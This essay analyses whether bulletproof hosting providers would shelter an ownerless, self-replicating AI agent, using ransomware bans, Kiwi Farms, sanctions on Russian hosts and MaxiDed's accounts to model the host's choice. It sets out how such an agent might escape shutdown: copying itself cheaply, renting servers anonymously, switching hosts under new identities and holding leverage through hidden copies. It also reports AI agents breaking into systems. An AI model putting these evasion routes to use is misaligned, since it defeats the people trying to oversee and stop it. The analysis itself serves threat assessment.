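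The ban affected every ransomware group, although only one had attacked the pipeline. The larger groups coped. REvil and Avaddon announced they would go "private", working with existing partners and accepting new ones by recommendation. Both also promised not to attack hospitals, schools or governments. Two smaller groups, Ako and Everest, had no such network of partners and appear to have shut down.

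DarkSide disappeared from public view the same week. In a message attributed to its administrator, the group said it had lost access to its servers and that someone had emptied its payment account. According to the message, the host's support staff would say only that this had happened "at the request of law enforcement agencies". If this was true, a host cut off its most notorious customer without warning. But The Record raised the possibility that the gang had made up the story to keep its affiliates' money. The US government denied involvement. CrowdStrike's *DarkSide Pipeline Attack Shakes Up the Ransomware-as-a-Service Landscape* reported that the people behind DarkSide had set up new infrastructure for their other tools after the supposed shutdown.

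Ransomware groups began getting around the forum bans within about ten weeks. By late July 2021, the threat-intelligence company Flashpoint was describing how a newer group, AvosLocker, did so. Exploit was still the leading source of ransomware advertising, and XSS carried plenty too. The forums had also never banned "initial access brokers", who sell ways into hacked networks and often worked with ransomware groups. Intel 471 had predicted at the time of the bans that the gangs were withdrawing from public view and would return under new names.

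### DDoS-Guard and Kiwi Farms

Kiwi Farms is a forum whose members harassed transgender people, feminists and people of colour, and published their private details. Clara Sorrenti, a transgender Canadian streamer, led a campaign against it. On September 3, 2022, Cloudflare stopped serving the site, citing an immediate threat to human life.

The forum's operator, Joshua Moon, had registered a Russian domain name on July 12, which Fortune (2022) took as a sign that he expected to lose Cloudflare. By Sunday the site was using DDoS-Guard, according to TechRadar's *Kiwi Farms dropped by second web hosting provider*, but on Monday DDoS-Guard dropped it too.

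DDoS-Guard said it did not have to decide whether websites broke the law and normally restricted access only in cases such as a court order, according to WFAA's *2nd web-hosting provider drops harassment site Kiwi Farms*. CTV News reported that the company, which mentioned no court order, ended service to Kiwi Farms after it received "multiple" complaints and looked at the site's content.

Ron Guilmette, an independent internet expert, had told Fortune that DDoS-Guard had dropped "seriously problematic" sites before, apparently after press inquiries. He wouldn't bet on it doing so again, because he thought Russians cared less since the invasion of Ukraine that February. So publicity mattered more than he expected, even to a company in a country at odds with the West. But DDoS-Guard lost very little by dropping Kiwi Farms, which had been its customer for about a day.

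There is no sign that DDoS-Guard took Kiwi Farms back. The forum returned briefly on a Chinese-administered domain with protection from VanwaTech, a small hosting company. In an earlier case involving 8kun, a message board popular with QAnon followers, a protection company called CNServers dropped VanwaTech's internet addresses within minutes of a phone call. VanwaTech's supplier then moved the addresses to DDoS-Guard, KrebsOnSecurity reported, so DDoS-Guard had accepted VanwaTech's addresses before it refused Kiwi Farms.

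In a partisan account reposted as *Kiwi Farms ISP and Service Provider Tier List*, Moon says that the large carrier Lumen later blocked his network, and that customers complained to Lumen and to regulators until its consumer arm lifted the block. If that is true, the forum spent a long time looking for network connections, but attention did not put it out of business.

### Hosts that kept notorious customers

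In September 2024, Virtualine, a Russian-speaking bulletproof host, told a user of the Exploit forum that its servers were available for all illegal activities "except for child contents and terrorism activities". But according to US prosecutors, Virtualine knowingly hosted a forum where people sold access to explicit images of minors and advertised hackers who would steal such images.

From January 2026, police in Germany, Canada and Australia warned Virtualine about the forum. So did a victim's lawyer and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American organisation that handles reports of CSAM. Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals* (2026) says Virtualine kept the forum online and helped its operators build a new site. Virtualine denies helping to spread CSAM. It called the sexual exploitation of children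 a crime against humanity in an open letter described by CNews' *Выведен из строя знаменитый «пуленепробиваемый» хостинг. Домен изъят ФБР* (2026).

In March 2026 Virtualine began selling an "additional protection plan". It promised that if it received an official request about a customer's server, it would move the server to a shell company with no visible connection to Virtualine and switch it back on. A host with such a plan can charge customers for protection from police attention, at least until the police target the host itself.

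Other hosts relied on their location. Allan Liska, an analyst at Recorded Future, said in CyberScoop's *Five Eyes just made life harder for bulletproof hosting providers* that he could trace attackers' use of Media Land back to at least 2015. Its customers included the ransomware groups LockBit, BlackSuit and Play. American officials had been investigating since 2019, according to CyberScoop's *Russian trio indicted for allegedly running bulletproof hosting providers that spurred cybercrime*, but the accused were in St. Petersburg. In a statement on Zservers, *Sanctioning Key Infrastructure Enabling Russia-Based Ransomware Attacks*, State Department spokesperson Bruce (2025) accused Russia of offering "safe harbor" to groups that attack the United States and its allies.

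Aeza, the St. Petersburg host of the drug market BlackSprut, claims to have dropped a customer who drew attention. Its co-founder Arseny Penzev, whom Russian police have arrested, said BlackSprut had been a reseller's client and that Aeza ended the reseller's contract because of the number of reports from Spamhaus (Vejnbender, 2025, *From Darknet to Disinfo*). The US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft* contradicts the part about the reseller, saying that Aeza's own technical director oversaw BlackSprut's move onto Aeza's servers.

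These examples probably overstate how often hosts keep notorious customers. Prosecutors publicise hosts that refuse to drop anyone, but they have nothing to announce when a host quietly closes a troublesome account.

### What sanctions and raids cost the hosts

Governments took action against at least five named bulletproof hosts in 2025 and 2026.

| Host | Main actions | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
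| Zservers | US, UK and Australian sanctions, February 11, 2025; Dutch police seized 127 servers the next day | No known account of a return |
| Aeza | Arrests in Russia, by April 2025; US sanctions, July 2025; further sanctions, November 2025 | Appointed a new chief executive, moved addresses to another company, and was still operating in December 2025 |
| Stark Industries | EU sanctions, May 20, 2025; Dutch raids on its successors, May 18, 2026 | Moved its network to new companies before the sanctions; lost more than 800 servers in the raids |
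| Media Land | US, UK and Australian sanctions, November 2025; US indictment unsealed July 2026 | No known shutdown |
| Virtualine | US seizure of its main domain and Dutch seizure of dozens of servers, announced October 2026 | Opened a new website within hours; parts of its network stayed reachable |

US sanctions freeze a company's American property and forbid Americans to deal with it, but they don't take its servers offline, so their effect on a Russian host depends largely on its suppliers abroad. Zach Edwards of the security company Silent Push told CyberScoop that Media Land would stay online until the networks carrying its traffic, one of which was British, cut it off.

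Aeza adapted quickly. After the arrests, it promised customers that a new director would be "the only significant change", and Qurium's *Disinformation, Malware and Drugs* found no sign of major changes to its operations. After the American sanctions, Silent Push saw blocks of Aeza's IP addresses begin moving to Hypercore, a British company, on July 20. CyberScoop reported that officials sanctioned Hypercore in November, along with Aeza's alleged new director and two companies that had supplied Aeza with technical infrastructure.

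The German carrier aurologic kept connecting Aeza's British company after the US and UK sanctions, according to Recorded Future's *Malicious Infrastructure Finds Stability with aurologic GmbH*. Aurologic's head argued that Aeza's Russian company was not its "contractual customer". He also said the volume of abuse was low and that aurologic complied with German law. A host with several companies thus gives its suppliers a reason to keep serving it.

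Stark Industries began moving its Russian infrastructure before EU sanctions took effect, with the first transfer dated to April 10, 2025 in Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead*. The press named its owners as upcoming targets 12 days before the EU imposed the sanctions. Stark then transferred its network to a new Dutch company and operated as "the.hosting". Tech Times' *Dutch FIOD Seizes 800 Servers of Bulletproof Hoster Powering Russian Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that attacks from the network continued almost uninterrupted until investigators seized the servers a year later. They arrested two men on suspicion of breaking sanctions law.

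Seizing machines therefore had more effect than naming companies, but it did not put Virtualine out of business. The letter on its new website said that it could rebrand and continue, perhaps within a day. The analytics firm TRM Labs described Virtualine as disrupted rather than shut down, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *FBI Seizes Domain of Bulletproof Hosting Provider Virtualine* (2026). Still, its network had become hard to reach from much of the internet.

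Silent Push counted 50 bulletproof hosts that had lost their autonomous system numbers in the previous 12 months. These numbers identify networks to one another, and American, British and other authorities warned in an advisory that a host can get a new one in two to five business days. So attention makes these businesses spend time and money on moving, and sometimes gets their owners jailed, but customers can often stay with the host under its next name.

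Customers are also harmed by attention they did not attract. The Dutch seizure of Virtualine's machines took hundreds of virtual servers offline, and police obtained data on more than 3,000 customers, according to Cybernews' *International crackdown takes bulletproof hosting provider offline*. An ownerless agent renting one of those servers would have lost it too, even if it had never provoked a complaint. Police would also have its email address and payment records, with nothing to identify them as an AI's.

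### How much attention an identified agent would bring

The official responses to the AI incidents of 2026 give some idea of how governments might react if a security firm showed convincingly that a server at a bulletproof host was running an AI agent with no owner. Australia held a parliamentary hearing. On September 25, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for dealing with AI incidents. On September 30, an official of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies.

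The agents that broke into computers and posted on a wiki came up in talks between heads of state. Phishing servers rarely get that much attention. The first confirmed ownerless agent might get even more, because it would have no company behind it to stop it and answer questions, as the earlier agents did. If nobody can be told to switch the agent off, officials' best remaining option may be to go to whoever controls the machine it runs on.

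A bulletproof host might draw less attention than these responses suggest. Axios reported that the commission's investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, so that attack cannot explain why it started. All of the responses concerned AI companies or other governments, and none is known to have been directed at a web host. An agency that can summon OpenAI may have no power over a reseller in Russia whose company is registered in the Seychelles.

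The attention an agent drew would also depend on what it had done. The Colonial Pipeline attack provoked the forum bans because drivers could not buy petrol, and DDoS-Guard acted on complaints about a site that people feared would get someone killed. An agent that kept notes and wrote code for money would be mainly a novelty. It might be in the news for a week, and later agents like it might get no coverage.

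The ransomware ban also suggests that an agent could be refused service because of what another agent did. XSS removed ransomware groups' advertisements whether or not those groups had attacked pipelines. If an ownerless agent caused a comparable disaster from a bulletproof host, other hosts might ban AI agents. They would have trouble enforcing the ban, since they would first have to work out which customers were agents.

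### Whether a state would shelter the agent's host

Russia's tolerance of hosts that attack foreigners depends partly on the home-country rule, which an ownerless agent might break by accident. A government could therefore see such an agent as a danger to its own banks and ministries, and press the host to remove it before it attacked anyone at home.

The XSS administrator's complaint about Peskov suggests that even attacks abroad can become inconvenient for the Kremlin. An AI incident might become inconvenient more quickly if the major powers had agreed that such incidents were a shared problem. But the channel announced in September 2026 is between the United States and China and does not include Russia, where many of the best-known bulletproof hosts operate.

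Russian authorities have also been slow to act on threats already inside the country, including BlackSprut, a drug market that was advertised. In the summer of 2024, while the authorities were slowing down YouTube, Aeza promoted services that helped Russians get around the restriction, and it is not known to have been punished. Since the authorities took so long to act on BlackSprut, they might never notice an AI agent that draws little attention.

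If the host's government did notice the agent, it might want the agent for itself. British officials say that a unit of Russian military intelligence worked with cybercriminals to recruit hackers, according to The Hacker News' *U.S. Sanctions First VPN Service and Malware Cryptor Seller Over Ransomware Support* (2026). That unit might also be interested in an agent that was good at breaking into foreign networks. It could order the host to hand over a copy, then run that copy on its own machines. If the unit began directing the agent on the host's servers, the agent would have an owner, and the host would be running it for a government.

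A host is therefore least likely to keep protecting an agent that attacks at random and serves no one's purposes. It might well keep protecting one that harms only people outside the host's country or does nothing noticeable.

### The argument from attention

The case for thinking that attention would keep ownerless agents out of bulletproof hosting has three premises:

1. People with power over the host will find out that one of its servers is running an ownerless agent.
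2. The trouble they can cause will cost the host more than the agent's business is worth, so the host will drop the agent.
3. An agent that has been dropped will not find another host.

If all three are true, an ownerless agent could not stay in bulletproof hosting for long. Each of them is open to challenge.

**An agent draws attention as an AI only if someone identifies it as one.** DarkSide published its victims' data on a blog, and Kiwi Farms had a public website under its own name. An agent that only stores files and calls a model running elsewhere has no reason to publish anything. If it scans or steals, the host will receive complaints about the server's activity and handle them as it would for any other customer, and nobody may ever learn that the customer was an AI. Even the volunteers who searched for AI agents' posts in 2026 mostly could not tell who was running the agents.

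People are more likely to identify the agent if it has escaped from a developer who is looking for it, or if it tells them what it is, for instance to raise money.

**A host may keep protecting customers who draw attention.** Media Land kept notorious ransomware groups as customers while American officials were investigating it, and Virtualine ignored warnings from police in three countries for most of a year. Dropping customers like these would have been expensive. According to CNews, Virtualine got 16.6% of its income from sextortion operations and 4.8% from ransomware groups, and its largest customer was a drug market.

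One server at MaxiDed's median price of $146 a month for packages that allowed abuse would bring in $1,752 a year. Few hosts would risk a raid for that, so the premise about cost is fairly plausible for an agent that is already famous. But the host would have to believe that the agent itself was increasing the risk. Virtualine's operators already faced the FBI because of other customers, so one more unwelcome server might have made little difference to them. They could also have charged the agent more for their protection plan.

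A host that depends on a Dutch data centre or a British carrier would probably drop the agent sooner than a host that owns its building in St. Petersburg, because Dutch and British suppliers answer to governments that have taken the AI incidents seriously.

**A refused customer may move elsewhere.** Kiwi Farms had new protection a day after Cloudflare dropped it, and Moon had registered a spare domain more than seven weeks earlier. REvil carried on through the network of affiliates it already had. The ransomware groups without such contacts appear to have closed. An agent whose only copy and only wallet were on the server could not move if the host cut it off without notice, as DarkSide said its host had done.

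An agent with a copy of itself and some money elsewhere could change hosts more easily than Kiwi Farms could. The forum needed its readers to find it, so each new supplier soon learned whom it was serving, and complaints followed. An agent has no readers, so it could open an account at another host with a new email address and a new wallet, and a host that never asks for names would be unable to tell that a competitor had just dropped the same customer.

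## Whether an AI customer would be welcomed, ignored or refused

A bulletproof host might welcome an ownerless agent, knowing what it is and wanting its business. It might ignore the agent, renting it a server without ever finding out what it is. Or it might find out and refuse, either turning the agent away or closing its account. The choice between welcoming and refusing depends largely on money, and MaxiDed's accounts can be used to estimate how much is at stake.

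### Why a host might want the business

Bulletproof hosts can have far more servers on offer than customers want to rent. MaxiDed's merchants listed 14,931 packages that allowed abuse, but customers bought only 3,066 of them. Noroozian and colleagues concluded that a lack of demand limited the business. MaxiDed lost about $306,000 in 2017 and another $185,000 in 2018 before police closed it that May.

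A bulletproof host that needs money, requires payment in advance and has no objection to AI should welcome an agent's order, because the agent would bring in money without running up a debt. No bulletproof host is known to have a written rule against AI customers.

The weakest step in this argument is the assumption that a host with no rule against AI customers would have no objection to them. Even lawful companies don't treat their lists of banned uses as complete. Capy's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which covers a commercial service offering AI agents and virtual machines, allows the company to act against unlisted uses if it reasonably believes they threaten its services, other customers or the public. A bulletproof host doesn't need such a clause, because its customers are unlikely to sue, and when the first AI customer tries to sign up, it could decide that it doesn't want any.

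An AI customer may also bring in too little money to matter. MaxiDed's fee on one of its riskier servers came to about $418 a year, so an agent that wrote to support every day could easily cost more than that in staff time.

MaxiDed's owners also did not depend on hosting for most of their income. Their file-sharing business, DepFile, made about $4.37 million in profit between 2013 and 2018, while the hosting business made $280,618 over its whole life. Noroozian and colleagues speculate that the owners valued MaxiDed mainly as a source of cheap, low-risk servers for DepFile. Owners in that position stand to lose far more from a police investigation than they would gain from one more customer.

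An agent would be more likely to be welcomed if it rented in bulk. A hundred servers at $174 a month, MaxiDed's median price at the highest risk level, would have brought in $208,800 a year before the merchants took their share. MaxiDed's total revenue in 2016, its best year, was $733,151. The operators would probably have given a customer of that size their full attention and tolerated some odd behavior, but few agents could pay that much.

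### Why a host might never notice

A host that asks no questions will ignore an AI agent if nothing about the account shows that the customer is an AI. Many bulletproof hosts advertise how little they ask. Whether the account would look ordinary depends on how the agent is built.

*Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from March 2026, argues that a self-copying agent built with OpenClaw wouldn't stand out, because it is "just another cloud-hosted web app that makes LLM calls". OpenClaw is a free program that lets a language model carry out long tasks. About 50 kilobytes of text files distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another, and the model can run on an AI company's computers. An agent can therefore copy itself by uploading a few files to a new server, which takes about a second, and starting OpenClaw there. It doesn't have to copy the model, which could mean moving a terabyte of data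 if the model is large.

The essay recommends that hosts prepare to detect servers that make frequent calls to AI companies and check them for signs of danger. A bulletproof host would gain little from doing so. It would also get many false alarms, since human customers' programs make the same calls.

An agent that runs its own model is much easier to notice. *Show HN*, a seller's post on a programmers' forum, says that running the large model DeepSeek V3 takes eight Nvidia H100 processors, at about $14,000 a month. This rough figure is 80 times MaxiDed's median price at the highest risk level. Even staff who had never asked a customer anything might wonder who was placing such an order.

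In the fictional scenario *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025), a cloud provider notices that several accounts are paying in cryptocurrency for large amounts of computing power and running programs that need an enormous amount of memory. It realises that the customer may be a highly capable AI. In reality, the same evidence would also fit a criminal gang running a large model for its own purposes, so a host would know that somebody was running an AI but not whether the AI was the customer.

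A host would therefore most likely ignore a small agent that pays on time and draws few complaints. The host wouldn't need to have any opinion about AI to do so.

### When refusing would pay

A host that has identified the agent as an ownerless AI still has to judge whether keeping it would cost more than it earns.

The host's calculation can be written as an inequality. Let *F* be the host's yearly income from the agent, *V* the value of the business to its owner, and *p* the amount by which the agent raises the yearly chance of losing that business. Keeping the agent pays if

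*F* > *p* × *V*

so the largest rise in risk that the host should accept is *F* / *V*.

MaxiDed's highest-risk packages, those that allowed address spoofing, had a median price of $174 a month. MaxiDed's 20% fee on a year's rent of $2,088 was about $418. If the business was worth the $280,618 it earned over its life, the largest acceptable rise in the yearly risk of closure would be 418 / 280,618, or about 0.15 percentage points. On that assumption, the host should refuse an agent that would raise the risk from, say, 10% to 10.2%.

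The table repeats the calculation for larger bills, assuming the host keeps all of any "abuse fee" and 20% of the rent.

| What the agent pays for | Host's income per year | Largest acceptable rise in the yearly chance of closure |
|---|---|---|
| One server at $174 a month | $418 | 0.15 percentage points |
| The same server, plus a $300 abuse fee every month | $4,018 | 1.4 points |
| One server at $14,000 a month | $33,600 | 12 points |
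| 100 servers at $174 a month | $41,760 | 15 points |

A higher price therefore matters more than the host's attitude to AI. If MaxiDed had charged an agent its $300 abuse fee every month, the agent would have been worth nearly ten times as much risk. But a human gang might pay $14,000 a month for the same hardware without attracting the attention that an ownerless AI could, so a host with only one such machine might prefer the gang.

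These figures ignore the cost of serving the agent, so they overstate its value as a customer. They also leave out staff, offices and equipment, which Noroozian and colleagues could not see in MaxiDed's records. But subtracting those expenses from MaxiDed's profit would make the business less valuable, and a risk to it easier to accept.

The value of the business is also uncertain. MaxiDed was losing money by 2017, so its owners had little future hosting profit to lose. But if DepFile would have closed along with MaxiDed, the amount at stake was the two businesses' combined profit of $4.65 million, and the acceptable rise for one server falls to 0.009 points. The owners also risked prison, and if they would have paid $1 million to avoid it, adding that to the $280,618 gives an acceptable rise of about 0.03 points.

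MaxiDed's history gives a rough idea of how much danger an ordinary customer posed to the host. Police closed it after a little over seven years, which suggests a yearly risk of closure of around 14%. Split equally among the 1,620 servers active at its peak, that is about 0.008 percentage points per server, one-eighteenth of the break-even figure for a $174 server. On these numbers, an agent would have to be about 18 times as dangerous as the average server before refusing it made sense.

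One closure is very little evidence for estimating a risk, and the danger was surely not spread evenly. MaxiDed also had fewer servers for most of its life, which would raise the average risk per server and lower the factor of 18. Still, an agent that stored files and wrote code would probably fall well short of that factor. An agent whose developer was looking for it, and whose server's address had appeared in a newspaper, might exceed that factor within hours.

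Even then, instead of refusing, the host could raise the price until the risk was worth taking, or take advantage of the agent. Ånestrand's fictional provider does not report its discovery to the authorities, because they would probably confiscate its machines without compensation. Someone at the company copies the AI's model and sells access to it on the dark web. A real bulletproof host would have even more reason to avoid the police, although selling copies of a stolen model would make it more notorious than renting the agent a server.

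A host that began to give the agent instructions and collect its earnings would become its owner, and so would no longer be serving an agent without one. *VET Your Agent* (2025), a paper on proving which program carried out an action, argues that an agent's autonomy is only nominal if the host can override it, impersonate it or manipulate its outputs. However, a host that merely could do these things would not yet be directing the agent.

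### Why one willing host may be enough

An agent needs only one host to accept it. Suppose it tells 20 bulletproof hosts that it is an AI with no human owner, and each independently has a 10% chance of accepting it. The chance that all 20 refuse is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one accepts is about 88%.

The 10% is only an illustration, because there are no data to estimate it from. With many hosts to ask, an agent could probably find one that would accept it even if each was unlikely to. An agent that wanted a spare host in case the first one dropped it would have a 61% chance of finding at least two.

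The assumption that hosts would decide independently is doubtful, because they read the same news and visit the same forums. In May 2021, three crime forums banned ransomware advertising within about two days. A well-publicised disaster involving an AI agent could make many hosts refuse at once.

Suppose there is an even chance of such a disaster. Each host's chance of accepting is 1% if it happens and 19% if it doesn't, so the average is still 10%. The agent's chance of finding a willing host is 99% without the disaster but only 18% after it, because nearly all the hosts are frightened at the same time. The average of the two is 58%, compared with 88% when the hosts decide independently. If all 20 hosts always made the same decision, the chance would be 10%.

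There may also be fewer hosts than brand names. Two merchants supplied 89% of MaxiDed's packages that allowed abuse, and Noroozian and colleagues note that merchants can move to other marketplaces when one closes. If five people made the decisions for 20 brands, the chance of finding a willing host would be 41%.

However, a general refusal would be hard to maintain if the agent had money. Once most hosts have turned it away, the rest can charge it much more, and a higher fee justifies a greater risk. An agent with only enough money for one ordinary server could not offer enough to change any host's mind.

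All of this applies to an agent that discloses that it is an AI. If it doesn't disclose this and the host doesn't ask, a single host could be about as likely to accept it as any other new customer.

### How the answer differs between hosts

An **automated marketplace** is the host most likely to ignore an agent. Even a merchant who recognised the agent might say nothing and continue to serve it when the operators would prefer to refuse it, because merchants at MaxiDed risked less than the operators. One merchant had obtained servers from 276 upstream providers and could tolerate losing an account with one provider, while the operators stood to lose the whole marketplace.

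A small host that vets customers would probably refuse the agent without considering whether it was an AI, because nobody the host trusted would recommend it. An agent with a recommendation would have a better chance, since the host would already have decided that the agent was worth some risk.

A small host may also need the rent more. If it were worth a tenth as much as MaxiDed and earned the same $418, it could accept a rise in risk ten times as large, about 1.5 percentage points. But its operator can face as long a prison sentence as the operator of a large host, and fear of prison is probably one reason hosts vet customers.

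An agent that harms only foreigners adds little risk for a **host with state protection**, so even a modest rent could make it worth keeping. But the host depends on the government's tolerance to survive, so it would hand over or remove the agent if an official told it to, however much the agent paid. Its decision is therefore harder to predict from prices than a marketplace's.

A **host run for ideological reasons** might accept the agent at a loss. An owner who believes that nobody should be able to take a server offline could see an AI that its developer wants to shut down as an ideal customer. But an owner with that belief might also distrust AI companies and see the agent as one of their products. No bulletproof host is known to have stated a position on AI customers, so there is no way to tell which view is more common.

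### Fear, sympathy and retaliation

A host might refuse an agent because it fears what the agent would do to the host itself. A customer already has an account on the host's systems, and a bulletproof host keeps things worth stealing, including its wallet and a list of criminals who would pay to keep their names secret. These hosts already serve some people who break into computers for a living, but they can usually guess what a human thief wants, and they may find an agent's aims harder to predict.

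An agent's task is a poor guide to how the agent will complete it. Axios described what it called Australia's first known autonomous AI hack, which started with a request to book a place in a sold-out fitness class. An agent's claim that it only wanted to store files might not reassure a host that had read the story.

The host's other customers might also fear that the agent would bring the police or break into their servers. On the figures above, the host's gain would disappear if the agent caused even one customer renting a $174 server to leave.

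A host might accept an agent out of sympathy, even if it would otherwise refuse out of fear or because the business wasn't worth it. *Personality Self-Replicators* says that people might help such agents because the agents persuade them, pay them or appeal to "misguided ideology". In Ånestrand's scenario, a few million people campaign for AI rights by early 2027, and 20% of the public thinks that AIs should have legal rights. No movement of that size exists, but it would take only one sympathetic owner for a bulletproof host to accept an agent.

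The calculation can include a host owner's sympathy as money the owner is willing to lose. If MaxiDed's operators had been willing to give up $5,000 a year to shelter an agent, they could have accepted a 1.9-point rise in risk for one server, about 13 times the purely commercial figure.

Fear of retaliation could lead a host to refuse an AI agent or to keep it, depending on when the host learns what the customer is. Before the agent has a server, the safest course is to turn it away, since it has lost nothing and has no particular reason to take revenge. After months as a customer, it may know the host's weaknesses, and the host might hesitate to remove it because it could flood the host's network or send police what it had learned. An ownerless agent couldn't be arrested for either, so it might have less to lose than a human customer.

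The threat depends on the agent having another copy elsewhere. The host usually could not rule this out, so the agent might benefit from the host's uncertainty without making a threat. But making the threat would give the host a new reason to get rid of the agent.

### What writers on rogue AI assume about renting servers

Much of the research on self-replicating AI concerns whether a model has the necessary skills. METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, has studied this since at least 2023. According to Marino and Juels, its tests for self-replication include setting up a Bitcoin wallet. A model that can do so has a way to pay for a server, but the test doesn't include a seller who could refuse it.

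*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, cites METR's 2024 work in arguing that replication would allow AI systems to operate beyond human control and oversight. It reports that models could already start cloud servers, and that the main remaining obstacles were identity checks, realistic security measures and the difficulty of setting up lasting installations. A bulletproof host that asks for no identity would remove the first obstacle, but an AI agent would still need the skills to keep a system running for months.

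The survey also claims that shutting down servers would become ineffective once an AI could replicate reliably. That is true only if the AI can find new servers faster than people close the old ones. Willing hosts would make this easier and a shared refusal by hosts would make it harder, so the claim depends on how hosts behave, which tests of the AI alone cannot measure.

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), researchers tested whether AI systems could copy themselves to another machine and start a working replica. The systems already had access to that machine, and the researchers had installed basic software on it. The experiment is therefore good evidence about copying, but it doesn't show whether anyone would rent such a system a server.

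*Personality Self-Replicators* treats hosts as the first people who could shut an agent down. It says this should work when the agent is visible on the open web and uses "a typical host", but would probably be harder if the agent were visible only on the dark web or ran on a distributed system with no single host. A bulletproof host is a further exception because it is a single company that could switch the agent off, but its business depends on not doing so. The essay also says that AI companies could cut off the models such agents rely on, though an agent could switch to another model.

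Ånestrand goes furthest in assuming that hosts would want AI customers. In his scenario, cloud providers profit so much from renting to rogue AIs that they strongly oppose a law requiring thorough identity checks. Many countries make it a crime to pay or assist a rogue AI, while others welcome them as extra workers. If countries divided this way, the welcoming ones would be an obvious place for bulletproof hosts to do business.

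The scenario is an imaginative forecast, and its dates are already in doubt. In it, about 100,000 rogue AIs are operating by November 2026, but by mid-October 2026 there was no known case of an ownerless agent renting a server. Its definition of a rogue AI also covers more than ownerless agents. Most of its rogue AIs exist to earn money, and most of those send some of it to the people or companies that released them. A bulletproof host dealing with one of these would indirectly be serving an ordinary criminal customer.

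Scale may be the strongest reason to doubt the more alarming predictions. A hundred thousand agents would need a lot of computing power, and the more they rented, the easier they would be to find. The bulletproof host MaxiDed never had more than 1,620 servers active at once. A host of that size might shelter a few agents for a long time, but to house a large population it would have to buy from many lawful suppliers, any of which might notice.

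### Companies that already sell servers to agents

At least one lawful business, Conway Research, openly treats AI agents as customers. It publishes a template for agents that it calls automatons, and a copy of its documentation on GitHub describes its cloud service as "infrastructure where the customer is AI". An agent can rent virtual machines, use models from several companies and register domain names. It pays in stablecoins (cryptocurrencies whose value is tied to ordinary money), and no human has to set up an account.

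Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, reports that the service requires no identity check. It describes an agent that monitors its own wallet, cuts its activity when money runs low and stops when the balance reaches zero. *Personality Self-Replicators* cites the project as an example of someone thinking it would be "really cool" to release self-replicating agents, so the motive may include enthusiasm as well as profit.

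An automaton may still have an owner. Its standard instructions give its creator "full audit rights", and a creator who uses those rights may be directing the agent or answering for it. If the creator lost interest and the agent kept paying its own rent, it would fit the case of an agent released and then abandoned. The instructions also forbid it to deny what it is, so an automaton that followed them would admit to being one if a bulletproof host asked.

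Autonomys' *An AI Agent That Manages Its Own Compute and Remembers Itself* promotes a similar idea. It describes a demonstration by Secret Network, a blockchain project, of what a "self-sustaining agent" could look like. The agent combines servers designed to keep data confidential with permanent storage. The piece markets the storage, and the demonstration does not show that agents are renting servers without people behind them.

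Other companies sell hosting for agents but expect the customer running the agent to be a person or a business. Agento runs OpenClaw agents on servers from the hosting company Hetzner. It allows one account per person or entity, demands accurate registration details and requires customers to follow Hetzner's rules as well as its own. Capy holds customers responsible for everything their agents do. Cloudways (2026), an established host owned by DigitalOcean, sells managed agents under an ordinary customer agreement.

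Conway's service shows that a seller can treat serving AI customers as a selling point, and that software can rent a server without a human account. It doesn't show that many ownerless agents have bought anything. It is also weak evidence about criminal hosts. Conway can advertise for AI customers because renting to them is not known to be illegal, and the publicity may help it. A bulletproof host already has customers whom the police want, and publicity could lead the police to them.

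Lawful sellers may make bulletproof hosts less willing to accept an agent that says what it is. A harmless agent with money could rent from a company like Conway, with little risk of losing its server in a raid on somebody else. The agents that came to bulletproof hosts instead would more often be those that lawful sellers had thrown out, or that expected to be thrown out once complaints began. A host that understood this would have reason to suspect even an agent that seemed harmless, and to charge it more or turn it away.
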